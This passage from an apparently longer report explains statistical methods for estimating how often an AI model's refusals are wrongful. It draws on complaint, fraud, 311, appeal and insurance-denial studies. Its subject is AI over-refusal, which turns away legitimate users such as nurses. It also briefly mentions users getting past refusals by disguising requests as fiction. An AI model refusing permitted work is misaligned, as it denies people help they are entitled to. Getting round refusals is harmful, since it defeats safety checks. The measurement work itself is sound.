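When some labels are missing, researchers can use the available ones and some stated assumptions to narrow an unknown quantity to a range, without guessing the missing labels. Economists call this partial identification.

*Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (Manski, 1988) illustrates the approach with a survey of homeless people in Minneapolis. Interviewers spoke to 106 men in December 1985 and could find only 64 of them six months later, of whom 21 had a home. That is 33% of the men they found, but the share among all 106 could be different, because men who had found homes may have been easier or harder to trace than the others. If none of the 42 missing men had a home, the share was 21 out of 106, or 20%. If all of them did, it was 63 out of 106, or 59%. The width of this range is the fraction of men with no second interview, so a bigger survey with the same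 dropout rate would not have narrowed it.

Suppose the developer in World B has experts read every complaint and nothing else. They find that 60% of the complaints concern wrongful refusals, and those refusals make up 1.2% of all refusals. The 98% of refusals that drew no complaint could all be justified or all be wrongful, so the wrongful share lies somewhere between 1.2% and 99.2%. The upper limit is almost uninformative, but the lower limit is still useful. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) uses successful appeals against content removals in a similar way.

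Manski and Molinari (2020) faced an equally wide range in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*. By 6 April 2020, Illinois had tested about 0.5% of its population. Without assumptions about the rest, the share of people infected could have been almost anything. But the state mostly tested people with symptoms or known contact with an infected person, so Manski and Molinari assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested ones. Using that assumption and a plausible range for the accuracy of negative tests, they estimated that the infection rate was between 0.1% and 51.7%.

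The equivalent assumption for refusals is that refusals without a complaint are wrongful no more often than refusals with one. In World B, this lowers the upper limit from 99.2% to 60%. If experts also read all the retries, and the developer assumes that silent cases are wrongful no more often than retries, the range narrows to about 5% to 36%, which includes the true value of 20%.

These assumptions could be false. People with harmful purposes may avoid complaining, which would support the assumption about complaints, but they may also be unusually persistent in rephrasing their requests. Refusals followed by a retry could then be wrongful less often than those followed by silence, and the upper limit would be too low. The developer can check by reading some of the silent cases.

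### An audit weighted by reaction group

To estimate the share of refusals that are wrongful, the developer needs experts to judge a random sample from every reaction group, including the silent one. The fraction of wrongful refusals in each sample estimates the fraction for the whole group. The developer then averages these estimates, weighting each by the size of its group. In World B, 1,000 refusals would give the following result.

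| Reaction | Refusals | Wrongful share in the audit | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 20 | 60% | 12 |
| Retry | 100 | 36% | 36 |
| Silence | 880 | about 17% | 152 |
| All | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |

The audit recovers the true share of 20%, and it distinguishes World B from World A, where 57% of the silent sample would have been wrongful. It also gives *a* and *b*. Complaints followed 12 of the 200 wrongful refusals, so *a* is 6%, and 8 of the 800 justified ones, so *b* is 1%.

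Silent cases in World B are the least likely to be wrongful, but they include 152 of the 200 wrongful refusals, or 76%. A company that read only complaints would find only 12 of the 200. It might also conclude that 60% of its refusals were mistakes, three times the true rate.

This calculation is essentially the correction for verification bias that Begg and Greenes published in 1983. As *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes it, the method finds the proportion of patients with the disease among those who had the definitive test, separately for each screening result, and assumes the same proportion among patients with that result who did not have the test. This works if the decision to give the definitive test depended only on the screening result. If doctors also considered other information, the estimate can be wrong, according to *Verification problems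 in diagnostic accuracy studies*. An AI company would make the same mistake if its auditors skipped long conversations or chose the complaints that had gone viral.

The weights also determine how auditors should divide their work among the groups. Suppose the company in World B can audit 300 refusals. If it audits 100 from each group, the margin of error for *w* is about 6.6 percentage points. If it ignores the reactions and picks 300 refusals at random, the margin is about 4.5 points. The best possible split, with about 256 silent cases, 37 retries and 7 complaints, only reduces this to 4.4. Reactions therefore barely help to estimate how often the model is wrong, even though a complaint is much more likely than a silent case to lead an engineer to a mistake.

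A small sample of silent refusals can give an unreliable estimate when few of them are wrongful. In simulations of medical tests, *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* found the standard corrections inadequate when there were few false negatives (sick patients whom the test had missed). If auditors read 50 silent refusals and find one wrongful, finding a second would double their estimate for silent refusals, and finding none would reduce it to zero. Because silent refusals make up 88% of all refusals, the overall estimate would change too.

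### What an audit takes for granted

An audit measures agreement with a standard, and the standard may be bad. Agarwal and colleagues define a wrong content moderation decision as one that conflicts with a fixed version of the platform's own policy, and stress that this standard is not an external truth. If an AI company's policy forbids answering any question about poisonous mushrooms, an audit against that policy will count a refusal to help a worried forager as justified.

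Auditors may also share the model's mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a moderation system, its appeal reviewers and its auditors often learn from the same rulebook. If all three misapply it in the same way, the audit finds few errors and few appeals succeed. Using evaluators with different backgrounds reduces this risk but does not remove it.

Even careful auditors make errors, so the mixture equation applies to them too. Suppose they recognise 90% of wrongful refusals and mistakenly mark 5% of justified ones as wrongful. In World B they would report 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 5% = 22%, close to the true 20%. But if only 2% of refusals were wrongful, they would report 6.7%, more than three times the true share. Lee and colleagues avoid this complication by assuming that human labels are correct and that any disagreements have been settled beforehand.

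Auditors should judge a refusal without seeing what the user did next. A retry often contains new information, such as the user's profession, and an auditor who reads it may judge the refusal wrongful because of information the model didn't yet have. This would inflate the share of refusals judged wrongful, particularly among those followed by a retry. An angry complaint could influence an auditor in a similar way.

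Some conversations may be off limits, for example because a business customer's contract forbids the company to read them. If auditors can sample from 90% of refusals and find 20% of those wrongful, then by Manski's reasoning the share for the whole product lies between 18% and 28%, since none or all of the remaining 10% could be wrongful.

Auditors can judge intent only from the text, so they also cannot tell how many innocent people a justified refusal turns away. If 95 of every 100 people who ask about a lethal dose are nurses, that might be a good reason to change the policy or give nurses a way to identify themselves, but an audit would not reveal that proportion.

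### Why the mix can change while the model stays the same

Developers may care more about trends than levels, but a fall in complaints shows that refusals are improving only if *a* and *b* stay constant, and both depend on who the users are. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) estimated how much a refusal reduces the chance that the user sends another message. For the same fixed version of GPT-4o, the reduction was 7.6 percentage points in a sample of general traffic and 2.9 points in a sample chosen to contain riskier prompts. Apart from statistical noise, that difference must come from the users and their requests. A product's mix of reactions could therefore change when its traffic does, even if the model stays the same.

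A change in the prompts users send can alter the mix of reactions even if *a* and *b* stay constant. In the earlier example of a model that moved to a product with more harmful requests, the wrongful share of refusals fell from 52% to 9%. With World B's complaint rates, the share of refusals that draw a complaint would fall from 3.6% to 1.5%. A manager might mistake this drop for an improvement in the model, which would still be making both kinds of error at the same rates.

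The wording of refusals can also change the complaint rate. If a politer message halves the chance of a complaint after both wrongful and justified refusals, the rate in World B drops from 2% to 1%, even though the model refuses the same requests.

An improvement can even raise the complaint rate. Suppose the developer in World B fixes 100 of the 152 wrongful refusals that users had silently accepted. The wrongful share of refusals falls from 20% to 11%, but the same 20 complaints now come from 900 refusals instead of 1,000, so the complaint rate rises from 2% to 2.2%. Agarwal and colleagues describe a similar effect in content moderation, where the ratio of confirmed user reports to removals can rise just because the platform removes less. They advise publishing the underlying counts along with the ratio.

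Measuring *a* and *b* once and reusing them can be worse than having no estimate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this kind of shortcut on AI judges that graded two models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, the judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. A correction that used the same error rates for both models ranked the weaker one first with high confidence.

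The same reversal could happen with refusals. Suppose a new model lowers the wrongful share in World B from 20% to 15%, but over the same year users become 50% more likely to complain, raising *a* to 9% and *b* to 1.5%. The complaint share rises to 2.6%. With last year's values of *a* and *b*, the formula would give a wrongful share of about 33%, making the better model look much worse. Training a model on user reactions can add to the problem, because the model's new behaviour may change which users stay and how they react. A new random audit in each period avoids relying on old reaction rates, and auditors can re-read some of the previous period's refusals to check that their standard has not changed.

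## Complaint studies: who complains when the harm is independently known

Worlds A and B used invented complaint rates. To measure how often wronged people complain, researchers need to count them without relying on their complaints. Some studies of faulty purchases, fraud and damaged street trees come close to doing this. Nearly everyone in the purchase and fraud studies had a real grievance, whereas an AI refusal may be justified. The studies therefore help to estimate *a*, the complaint rate after wrongful refusals, but provide little evidence about *b*, the rate after justified ones.

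### Faulty purchases

*Consumer Response to Unsatisfactory Purchases* (Best and Andreasen, 1977) reports a survey from early 1975, in which interviewers from a consumer group telephoned 2,419 people in 34 cities and asked about 34 common products and services. For each recent purchase, the interviewers asked dissatisfied people what the problem was and satisfied people how the purchase could have been better. They then asked whether anyone in the household had done anything about the problem.

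Households did nothing about 60.3% of roughly 8,000 problems. In 30.7% of cases they only complained to the seller, and in 6.4% they only changed what they bought or where they bought it. 1.2% of the problems reached third parties such as courts and consumer agencies.

The complaint rate depended heavily on the purchase. Excluding problems that concerned only price, people complained about 72% of problems with dentures and hearing aids but 14% of problems with cosmetics. They complained about 66% of problems with appliance repairs but 33% of those with medical or dental care, perhaps because they were reluctant to challenge a doctor. Among problems that people raised without prompting, they complained about 66% of obvious faults, such as a broken item, and 42% of matters of judgement, such as poor design.

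In *Complaint as a Problem Solving Mechanism* (1978), critics objected that the interviewers came from an activist group, had little training, and probed so much that minor defects seemed important. Counting minor defects would lower the complaint rate, since few people bother to complain about them. But even when people had called a purchase unsatisfactory before any probing, 48% of the problems that went beyond price led to no complaint. A more basic weakness is that the same person reported both the problem and the complaint, so nobody checked that the problem was real.

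Users can see that a model refused, but whether it should have is often a matter of judgement, and the loss is usually small. Both facts suggest a low complaint rate. Partial answers may draw even fewer complaints, because users may not notice what the model left out. However, clicking a button is much easier than returning a product, which could raise the rate.

About a third of contacts with sellers involved returning the item. Many of these customers presumably wanted the problem with their own purchase fixed, and the nearest equivalent for a refused user may be retrying the request. The 30.7% figure is therefore a poor predictor of how many wrongly refused users will click thumbs-down.

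### Complaints the firm never hears

In 1988 Singh tested three existing classifications of consumer complaints on data about what people intended to do in four situations. None fit well. He built a new classification from one of the data sets, and it also fit the other three. It distinguishes complaints to the firm, private responses such as warning friends or buying elsewhere, and complaints to third parties.

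Boote (1998), in *Towards a Comprehensive Taxonomy and Model of Consumer Complaining Behaviour*, objected that people can also spread bad word of mouth in public, and that they may turn to third parties only when other kinds of complaint have failed. The 1975 survey gives mixed support to the second claim. More than half of the complaints to third parties had not gone to the seller first, often because the seller had closed or was hard to reach.

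An AI developer can count thumbs-down clicks and support tickets, but will miss a user who warns colleagues or takes the question to a competitor. An angry public post is harder to classify because it is a warning to friends that the company can also read. The value of *a* therefore depends on which channels the developer counts.

### Fraud victims who never complained

In the 1975 survey, households with the highest social status complained about 99 of every 1,000 purchases, while those with the lowest complained about 61. Part of the gap arose because poorer households reported fewer problems. Best and Andreasen doubted that these households had bought better goods, but they could not check.

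Raval (2018), in *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, had better information about who was harmed. He worked at the US Federal Trade Commission and used nine completed fraud cases in which the company's own customer records showed whom it had cheated. He compared these records with Consumer Sentinel, a database of complaints made to government agencies and private bodies such as the Better Business Bureaus. Five of the nine cases show the range of results.

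| Case | Victims | Complaints per 1,000 victims | Approximate average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case B (company's name withheld) | 12,311,307 | 0.35 | $40–90 |
| Ideal (payday loan applications) | 2,010,169 | 0.70 | $30–40 |
| WinFixer (computer security) | 304,493 | 3.5 | $60 |
| AdvStrategy (business opportunity) | 11,361 | 28.3 | $2,200 |
| MoneyNow (business opportunity) | 1,801 | 143.8 | $2,800 |

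The complaint rate was about 400 times as high in the MoneyNow case as in Case B. Even so, at least 85% of MoneyNow's victims left no complaint in the database, though some may have complained only to the company. Complaint rates in these cases may be higher than for fraud in general, because Raval included only companies with at least 150 complaints.

In the Ideal case, mostly Black areas produced about 30% fewer complaints per victim than the national average. They produced 82% more complaints per head, but they also had 162% more victims per head (1.82 / 2.62 ≈ 0.69). Without the lists of victims, the higher number of complaints per head could be mistaken for a greater willingness to complain.

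Raval then combined all nine cases and adjusted for differences in income, education, age and other characteristics. He estimated that complaints per victim fall by 61% as the Black share of an area's population rises from 0% to 100%, and by 43% for the same rise in the Hispanic share. These figures compare postal areas because he did not know the ethnicity of individual victims.

The gap may exist because some victims did not know that a company had cheated them, or where to complain. But it was also large in cases where the average loss exceeded $2,000, which few victims could have overlooked. It also appeared in complaints to the non-governmental Better Business Bureaus, which counts against distrust of government as the main reason. Raval suggests that lower trust in society generally may be responsible, though he found only limited evidence for this.

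He also proposed weighting complaints to correct for this, so that if victims in one area are half as likely to complain as those in a typical area, each complaint from that area should count twice. In 2015, the raw rate of fraud complaints was 30% to 40% higher in areas where almost everyone was Black than in areas with no Black residents. After weighting, the estimated victimisation rate was about 3.5 times as high.

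An AI developer could use similar weights for users who write in different languages. Suppose an audit finds that 6% of wrongful refusals in English lead to a complaint, but only 2% of those in Bengali. Each complaint then represents about 17 wrongful refusals in English and 50 in Bengali. The developer should apply the weights only to complaints that experts have upheld. Otherwise it would also multiply complaints about justified refusals. Raval did not have this problem because the companies in his cases had cheated their customers.

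### Two reports of one fallen tree

A city doesn't know about fallen trees and potholes that nobody reports, so if one neighbourhood sends fewer reports than another, it may have fewer problems, or its residents may be less likely to report them. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (2025) cites a study by Casey, Wilson and Yokum in Washington, D.C., where residents' reports of rodents did not accurately predict what inspectors found.

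*Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) separated the two explanations using repeated reports of the same incident, which many city agencies already record.

1. Assume that reports of a fallen tree arrive independently of one another, at an average rate of λ per day for as long as the tree lies there. The average wait for the first report is then 1/λ days.
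2. Start counting at the first report, which shows that the tree has fallen. Leave that report out of the count, because every tree in the records has at least one.
3. Stop counting when the city inspects the tree or sends a crew, or after a fixed limit such as 100 days.
4. Add up the further reports for all trees of the same kind and divide by the total number of days counted. The result is an estimate of λ.

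The choice of when to stop counting matters because a count that always stopped just before the second report would be zero, no matter how eager residents were to report. Liu and colleagues proved that the method is valid if the reporting rate affects when the count starts and ends only through the reports already received.

Suppose two districts each have 10 reported trees, and the city counts further reports over a total of 60 days in each. Residents send 12 in the north and 3 in the south. The estimate of λ is 0.2 per day in the north and 0.05 in the south, so the average wait for a first report is 5 days and 20 days, respectively.

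Suppose also that a tree lies in the street for 10 days before someone removes it. According to the model, the chance that anyone reports it in that time is 1 − e<sup>−10λ</sup>, or 86% in the north and 39% in the south. The 10 reported trees in each area therefore imply about 12 fallen trees in the north and 25 in the south. Someone who compared only the total number of reports, 22 in the north and 13 in the south, would have thought that the north had the bigger problem.

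Liu and colleagues applied the method to 223,416 requests about New York street trees between 2017 and 2020, using a regression to compare similar incidents in different places. For one kind of hazardous tree, the estimated wait for a first report was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For one kind of root or pavement problem, it was 111 days in Manhattan and 221 days in Queens. People tended to report problems faster in denser, richer and whiter areas, and in areas with more college graduates.

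The researchers checked these estimates using Tropical Storm Isaias, which hit New York on 4 August 2020, so they knew roughly when many of the trees had fallen. When they sorted incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay, the average predicted and actual delays had a correlation of 0.88. For individual incidents the correlation was only 0.20, so the method estimates delays much better for types of incident than for single cases. In the model, about two thirds of incidents cannot receive a second report, perhaps because they are personal requests, such as asking the city to prune a tree.

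Correcting for under-reporting can also improve forecasts. In *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing*, Agostini, Pierson and Garg (2024) found that a model with this correction predicted future reports more accurately than other models.

The duplicate-report method suits public incidents that strangers can notice separately, but Liu and colleagues warn that it does not easily handle private ones, such as bed bugs in a flat. In *Estimating Reporting Bias in 311 Complaint Data*, Boxer, Hong and colleagues (2025) later developed ways to estimate how many heating and hot-water failures New Yorkers leave unreported. They note that the city mostly inspects buildings in response to complaints, so it is less likely to discover or promptly fix an unreported problem. A developer that corrects refusals only after complaints would similarly neglect users who don't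 complain.

### Could repeated refusals serve the same purpose?

A refusal is also private, because normally only one user sees it. But many people may send nearly the same request, and a developer could treat those refusals as one incident that many people can report.

Unlike the city, the developer has logs showing how many of these requests the model refused, so it can divide complaints by refusals without estimating anything from duplicates. However, it does not know whether the refusals were wrongful, and repeated complaints cannot establish this. Forty complaints about refused questions on lethal doses could all concern justified refusals. In New York, Liu and colleagues used only incidents that the city had inspected. The equivalent here would be to have an expert judge whether each group of refusals was justified.

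Suppose a complaint leads an expert to review refusals of the judo question and find them wrongful. Before the developer fixes the error, the model refuses 300 more people who ask the same thing, and 9 of them complain. The estimate of *a* for this question is 9/300, or 3%. It leaves out the complaint that prompted the review, as the city method leaves out the first report. The same method applied to groups of justified refusals would give an estimate of *b*.

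This could save experts a lot of work, since one judgement would cover hundreds of refusals. But if experts review only groups that have drawn a complaint, they will tend to miss the kinds of refusal users rarely complain about, and the estimates will be too high. Choosing groups at random, with larger groups more likely to be chosen, would avoid this.

The same verdict must also be right for every request in a group. Two people may type the same question about a drug after one has said she is a nurse and the other has said he wants to hurt someone. An expert therefore needs to check both the wording of the question and some of the conversations in each group.

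Complaints within a group may not be independent either. A popular post about a refusal can prompt hundreds of people to try the same question and complain. One person may also complain repeatedly. Liu and colleagues used anonymised caller details to remove repeat reports, which a service without accounts could not easily do.

An outside researcher who has only public posts is in a position more like the city's, because they do not know how many refusals occurred. Counting how many people separately report the same refusal might show which kinds of refusal users publicise most readily. But someone who sees an existing post may reply to it instead of writing their own, and the posts would still not show which refusals were wrongful.

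### When ten people send most of the complaints

A large number of complaints can come from very few people. According to the Maryland Aviation Administration's *Annual Operations and Noise Report* (2026), Baltimore/Washington airport received 147,814 noise complaints in 2024 from 412 people. Ten of them sent 122,422 (83%), or about 33 each per day. The other 402 averaged 63 each over the year.

Most of the complaints came from places where aircraft noise averaged below 50 decibels on a scale that gives extra weight to noise at night. Homes can qualify for federal help with noise only at 65 decibels or above. The number of complaints was therefore a poor guide to where the noise was worst, though the complaints may still have been justified, because an average can hide individual loud flights.

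Other airports have had similar experiences. Dourado and Russell (2016), in *Airport Noise NIMBYism*, found that one household made 6,852 of the 8,760 complaints to Reagan National Airport in 2015, or about 19 a day. They argued against stricter noise limits and worried that a tiny minority was influencing policy. But someone who complains this often may still have a real grievance. A spokesman for the airport authority called the complaints "completely valid", according to Fox News' *Reagan National Airport officials received 6500 complaints from one person in 2015*.

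One person can change which problem looks most common. In the 2022 fiscal year, the US Department of Education's civil rights office received 18,804 complaints. Higher Ed Dive reported that a single person had filed 7,339 of them, all about sex discrimination. Those complaints made sex discrimination the largest category, with 9,498 in total. Without them, it would have had 2,159, fewer than disability (6,467) or race (3,239).

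A user who clicks thumbs-down after every refusal could distort a developer's figures in the same way, so the developer should count people as well as complaints. The FAA's *Responding to the Nation's Aviation Noise Concerns, 2025* (2026) does this, and lists 76 helicopter complaints from one postal area in Virginia as coming from two people.

Counting each person only once would also be an error, because a pharmacist whom the model wrongly refuses 50 times has had 50 wrongful refusals. To estimate *a*, the developer can record whether each wrongful refusal led to a complaint, then check how much the estimate changes without the most frequent complainers.

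### Complaints about decisions that followed the rules

None of these studies measures how often people complain after a decision that was right by the provider's own standard, so they give no value for *b*, which the mixture equation also needs. Consumer researchers do study unjustified complaints. *Legitimate and illegitimate consumer complaining behavior* (Arora and Chakraborty, 2020) reviews this work to help firms control fake complaints while still giving genuinely dissatisfied customers a way to seek redress. Those fake complaints differ from a nurse's sincere complaint about a justified refusal.

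Airport noise is a closer comparison. In 2024, 98% of departures and 85% of arrivals at Baltimore/Washington followed the airport's voluntary noise procedures, but the airport still received more than 140,000 complaints. Residents may reasonably think the rules are too lax, just as users may object to an AI company's policy, but the number of complaints doesn't measure how often anyone broke the rules.

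## Appeals: what overturned decisions prove

An appeal produces better evidence than a complaint because someone has to judge the case again. When a platform restores a post after an appeal, it has in effect admitted a mistake. The number of restored posts can prove a minimum number of errors, but it is a poor guide to the total.

### A minimum number of errors

Agarwal and colleagues built a formal test on this idea. Suppose a platform removes *D* posts, *F* of those removals conflict with the platform's own policy, and it reverses *R* of them after appeals. Nobody knows *F*. But if each reversal corrects a real error, the reversed removals are all among the wrongful ones, so

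*R* ≤ *F*.

This holds no matter who appeals. If only a few users do, *R* will be far below *F*, but it cannot exceed *F*. Self-selection makes complaints an unreliable estimate of the error rate, but with appeals it only makes *R* a looser lower bound on *F*.

In the paper's example, a platform promises that no more than 3% of its removals will be wrongful. It removes one million posts, which allows 30,000 errors, and then reverses 47,000 of those removals on appeal. At least 4.7% of the removals were therefore wrongful, so the platform knows it missed its target without auditing any posts.

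Some reversals may themselves be mistakes or favours to angry users. If *ε* is the fraction of reversals that do not correct a real error, the bound becomes *F* ≥ (1 − *ε*)*R*. With 47,000 reversals, the minimum stays above 30,000, and the finding holds, as long as *ε* is below 1 − 30,000/47,000, or 36.2%.

The platform does not have to wait for every appeal either. It would pass 30,000 reversals after about 64% of the 47,000 had come in, or after only 20% if the total were going to be 150,000.

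The argument needs five assumptions:

1. Every reversal concerns one of the *D* decisions. A removal in December that the platform reverses in January counts with December's removals.
2. No decision counts twice.
3. The reviewer had the same evidence as the first decision-maker, and applied the same version of the policy just as strictly.
4. Granting an appeal means that the original decision conflicted with the policy, apart from the fraction *ε*.
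5. The platform set its target for this particular group of decisions before it saw the results.

Agarwal and colleagues expect that when reversals exceed a target, the most likely explanation is that the first assumption does not hold. For example, a platform's list of restored posts may mix successful appeals with posts it restored in bulk after withdrawing a faulty classifier.

The bound still holds when reviewers wrongly reject appeals, because these errors only make *R* smaller. Such errors may be common. Agarwal and colleagues cite European Commission figures for the independent bodies that settle disputes between users and platforms in the EU. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. However, people who take a dispute that far are unlikely to be typical.

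The paper is purely theoretical, and nobody has yet reported using the test on a platform's records. All three researchers work at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and makes this kind of decision itself.

### Why a low count proves little

A platform with few reversals may make few errors, or it may have users who seldom appeal. In World B from the statistics section, 20% of refusals are wrongful, but only 2% of refusals draw a complaint. Suppose the company treats every complaint as an appeal and has promised that at most 5% of its refusals will be wrongful. Even if it upheld every complaint, it would reverse only 2% of refusals, so counting reversals could never expose the broken promise. Agarwal and colleagues want companies to report such a result as "uninformative", under a rule they fix before looking at the data.

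A company can also lower *R* by granting fewer appeals, without correcting anything. It has more reason to do this if it defines accuracy as the share of its decisions that nobody has overturned. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is, but does not define accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the law appears to permit this definition, which would make the test circular.

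An alarm that goes off when reversals exceed an audit's upper limit for wrongful removals can't detect bad moderation, because the limit rises as moderation gets worse. Suppose 20,000 of a million removals are wrongful, and an audit correctly puts the number at no more than 24,000. Reversals cannot exceed 20,000, so the alarm stays off. If moderation deteriorates until 60,000 removals are wrongful, a sound audit will raise its limit to perhaps 65,000, and the alarm will still stay off. It can go off only if the audit or one of the assumptions has failed. To detect bad moderation, the platform needs a target that doesn't change with its performance.

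### Denied health care

American health insurers publish some of the most detailed figures on appeals. Many plans require prior authorisation, meaning a doctor must get the insurer's approval before a treatment. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, covers private plans within Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65. It compares them with traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers bills for care already given under plans that individuals buy through HealthCare.gov. The last column of the table multiplies the two before it.

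| Type of decision | Denials | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Successful appeals as a share of denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorisation, 2024 | 4.1 million | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Traditional Medicare, prior authorisation, 2022 | 72,029 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% |
| HealthCare.gov plans, in-network claims, 2024 | about 85 million | 0.3% | about 34% | about 0.1% |

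The 80.7% covers only the Medicare Advantage denials that were appealed in 2024, so it isn't the share of all denials that were wrong. Insurers fully or partly overturned about 380,000 denials, or 9.3% of the total, and upheld another 2.2%. Nobody appealed the remaining 88.5%. Even if every appeal reached the right result, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9.3% to 97.8%.

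*Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), an audit by the HHS Office of Inspector General, provides a check on the estimate. Investigators drew a random sample of 250 prior authorisation denials that 15 of the largest insurers had issued in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts, and physicians where a case depended on medical need, judged whether the eligible requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. The investigators estimated that 13% of the denials were for requests that met the rules. In 2019, more than 80% of appeals succeeded, a rate over six times the audit's estimate of the share of denials that were wrongful.

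The audit also shows that the appeals system missed most wrongful denials. Only 3% of all denials were wrongful and reversed within three months, which left more than three quarters of the wrongful denials in place. Insurers reversed every wrongful denial in the sample that patients or doctors appealed, but most did not appeal.

Some successful appeals may not have corrected an error. In 2018, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General, insurers overturned 86,193 of 1.5 million prior authorisation denials on appeal, or 5.7%. That is nearly twice the 3% from the audited week. The figures come from different years, the audit stopped counting after three months, and its estimate has a sampling error. Even so, the figures suggest that *ε* could be close to a half, which is above the limit in the moderation example. KFF suggests that the first request may have lacked documents that the doctor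 supplied with the appeal.

The first decision may still have been wrong even when an appeal includes new documents. One insurer refused a CT scan for a woman with endometrial cancer and approved it five weeks later, after her doctor appealed and sent more information. The audit's physicians found that the original request already contained enough information to justify the scan. A researcher who excluded every appeal with new evidence would have missed this error.

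The audit's result also depends on its standard. Some insurers refused a CT scan or MRI because the patient had not had an X-ray first, which the insurers required but Medicare did not. The investigators counted these requests as meeting Medicare's coverage rules, but could not say whether the government would consider the denials improper, because its guidance on insurers' extra criteria was too vague.

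Overturn rates are no better for ranking insurers. In 2024, they ranged from 51.0% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene. Kaiser's members appealed only 1.6% of denials, compared with 19.9% at CVS. An insurer may have a high overturn rate because it denies carelessly, because its first reviewers often lack documents, or because only people with very strong cases appeal.

Many patients may not know that they can appeal. In a 2023 survey that KFF cites, 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to take a denial to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51% were unsure. Other claims may be paid without an appeal after the provider resubmits them, and HealthCare.gov insurers do not count these as denied. A chatbot user who rephrases a refused question is doing something similar, and would not appear in a count of appeals.

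### Which disputes reach a judgment

Legal scholars faced the same problem when they tried to learn about the law from the share of trials that plaintiffs win. Most disputes settle before trial, and Priest and Klein argued in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984) that the ones that reach judgment are not representative of the rest. Klerman and Lee explain Priest and Klein's model in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (2025).

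Imagine placing every negligence dispute on a line according to how careless the defendant was. The legal standard is a point on the line, and the plaintiff wins if the case lies at or beyond it. Both sides know where the standard is, but each can only estimate where their own case lies. From that estimate, each works out the plaintiff's chance of winning, *P*<sub>p</sub> for the plaintiff and *P*<sub>d</sub> for the defendant. If *J* is the sum at stake, and a trial costs the two sides together *K* more than a settlement, they go to trial when

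*P*<sub>p</sub> − *P*<sub>d</sub> > *K*/*J*.

Suppose *J* is $100,000 and *K* is $20,000, so the parties go to court only if their estimates differ by more than 20 percentage points. If the plaintiff thinks the case lies exactly on the standard, she puts her chance of winning at 50%. A defendant whose estimate is one standard deviation more favourable to him puts her chance at 16%. The difference is 34 points, so they go to court. Now suppose the plaintiff's estimate is two standard deviations on the losing side, and the defendant's is one further. They put her chance at about 2% and 0.1%, so they settle, even though they disagree about the facts as much as before.

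Trials therefore consist largely of close cases. As both sides get better at predicting the outcome, the cases that still go to trial are increasingly those close to the standard, and the plaintiffs' success rate approaches 50% wherever it is set. This assumes that both sides have the same amount at stake. Priest and Klein concluded that we can't infer from the success rate at trial whether the law favours plaintiffs or whether most claims have merit.

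In *Inferences from Litigated Cases*, Klerman and Lee (2014) replied that this goes too far because selection is only partial. Some one-sided cases still reach trial, so a change in the law can shift the success rate. Gelbach (2016) called their advice to use such data unduly optimistic. In their later review, Klerman and Lee find a large body of evidence that tried cases are unrepresentative, but only modest support for the prediction of 50%.

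The 50% prediction does not apply to appeals against an insurer or an AI company, because the user alone decides whether to appeal and there is usually no bargaining. But the dispute about selection still matters for anyone who tracks an overturn rate over time. Suppose users of an AI assistant appeal against 100 blatantly wrongful refusals and 100 borderline ones, and half of the borderline ones are wrongful. The company overturns all 150 wrongful refusals, or 75% of the total. It then fixes the blatant errors, and the next year it receives only the borderline appeals and overturns 50%. The fall correctly reflects an improvement, as Klerman and Lee would expect. But the rate would have fallen by the same amount if the company had fixed nothing and the users with blatant cases had moved to a competitor.

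### When a second attempt gets an answer

For AI refusals, *D* is the number of refusals, *F* the number of wrongful ones and *R* the number that a reviewer has reversed. Under the bound, the wrongful share is at least *R*/*D*. The false refusal rate is *F* divided by the number of acceptable requests. That number cannot exceed the number of all requests, *N*, so the rate is at least *R*/*N*. In the earlier example of a product with 10,000 requests and 189 refusals, if reviewers reverse five refusals, the wrongful share must be at least 2.6% and the false refusal rate at least 0.05%. Both minimums are correct but weak, since the actual figures were 52% and 1%.

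In conversation logs, users often ask again after a refusal and sometimes get an answer. Counting those answers as successful appeals would yield a much larger set of reversals, but it would violate the assumptions behind the bound.

One problem is that the user may give the model new information before it reverses a refusal. For example, a user asks for the highest safe dose of a sedative and the model refuses. She then says that she is a nurse and describes the patient, and the model answers. Both responses may have been right, because the model had more information the second time. Agarwal and colleagues treat the second response as a new decision, which doesn't prove that the first was wrong. Workaround attempts raise a similar problem, because getting the answer by disguising the request as fiction may show only that the disguise worked.

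Refusals can also be reversed by chance, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and may refuse a message once but answer it the next time. Suppose the policy forbids answering a certain request, and the model refuses it 80% of the time. If 1,000 refused users send the same message again in a fresh conversation, about 200 will get an answer. An analyst who counted these as reversals would report 200 wrongful refusals when there were none, and overlook 200 harmful answers. In the bound, *ε* would be 100%. When a model both refuses and answers the same request under a policy that leaves it no discretion, one of the responses must be wrong, but we can't tell which from the inconsistency alone.

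A policy change, such as Fable 5.1's looser rules on finding security flaws, can mislead in the same way. If the newer model answers a request that the older one refused, that doesn't prove the older model misapplied its rules.

For an appeal to be valid, the reviewer would need to see only the conversation up to the refusal and apply the policy in force at the time. Users would still want to explain themselves, and a company could let them, as long as it recorded refusals that were wrong from the start separately from those overturned because of the explanation.

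### What developers let users contest

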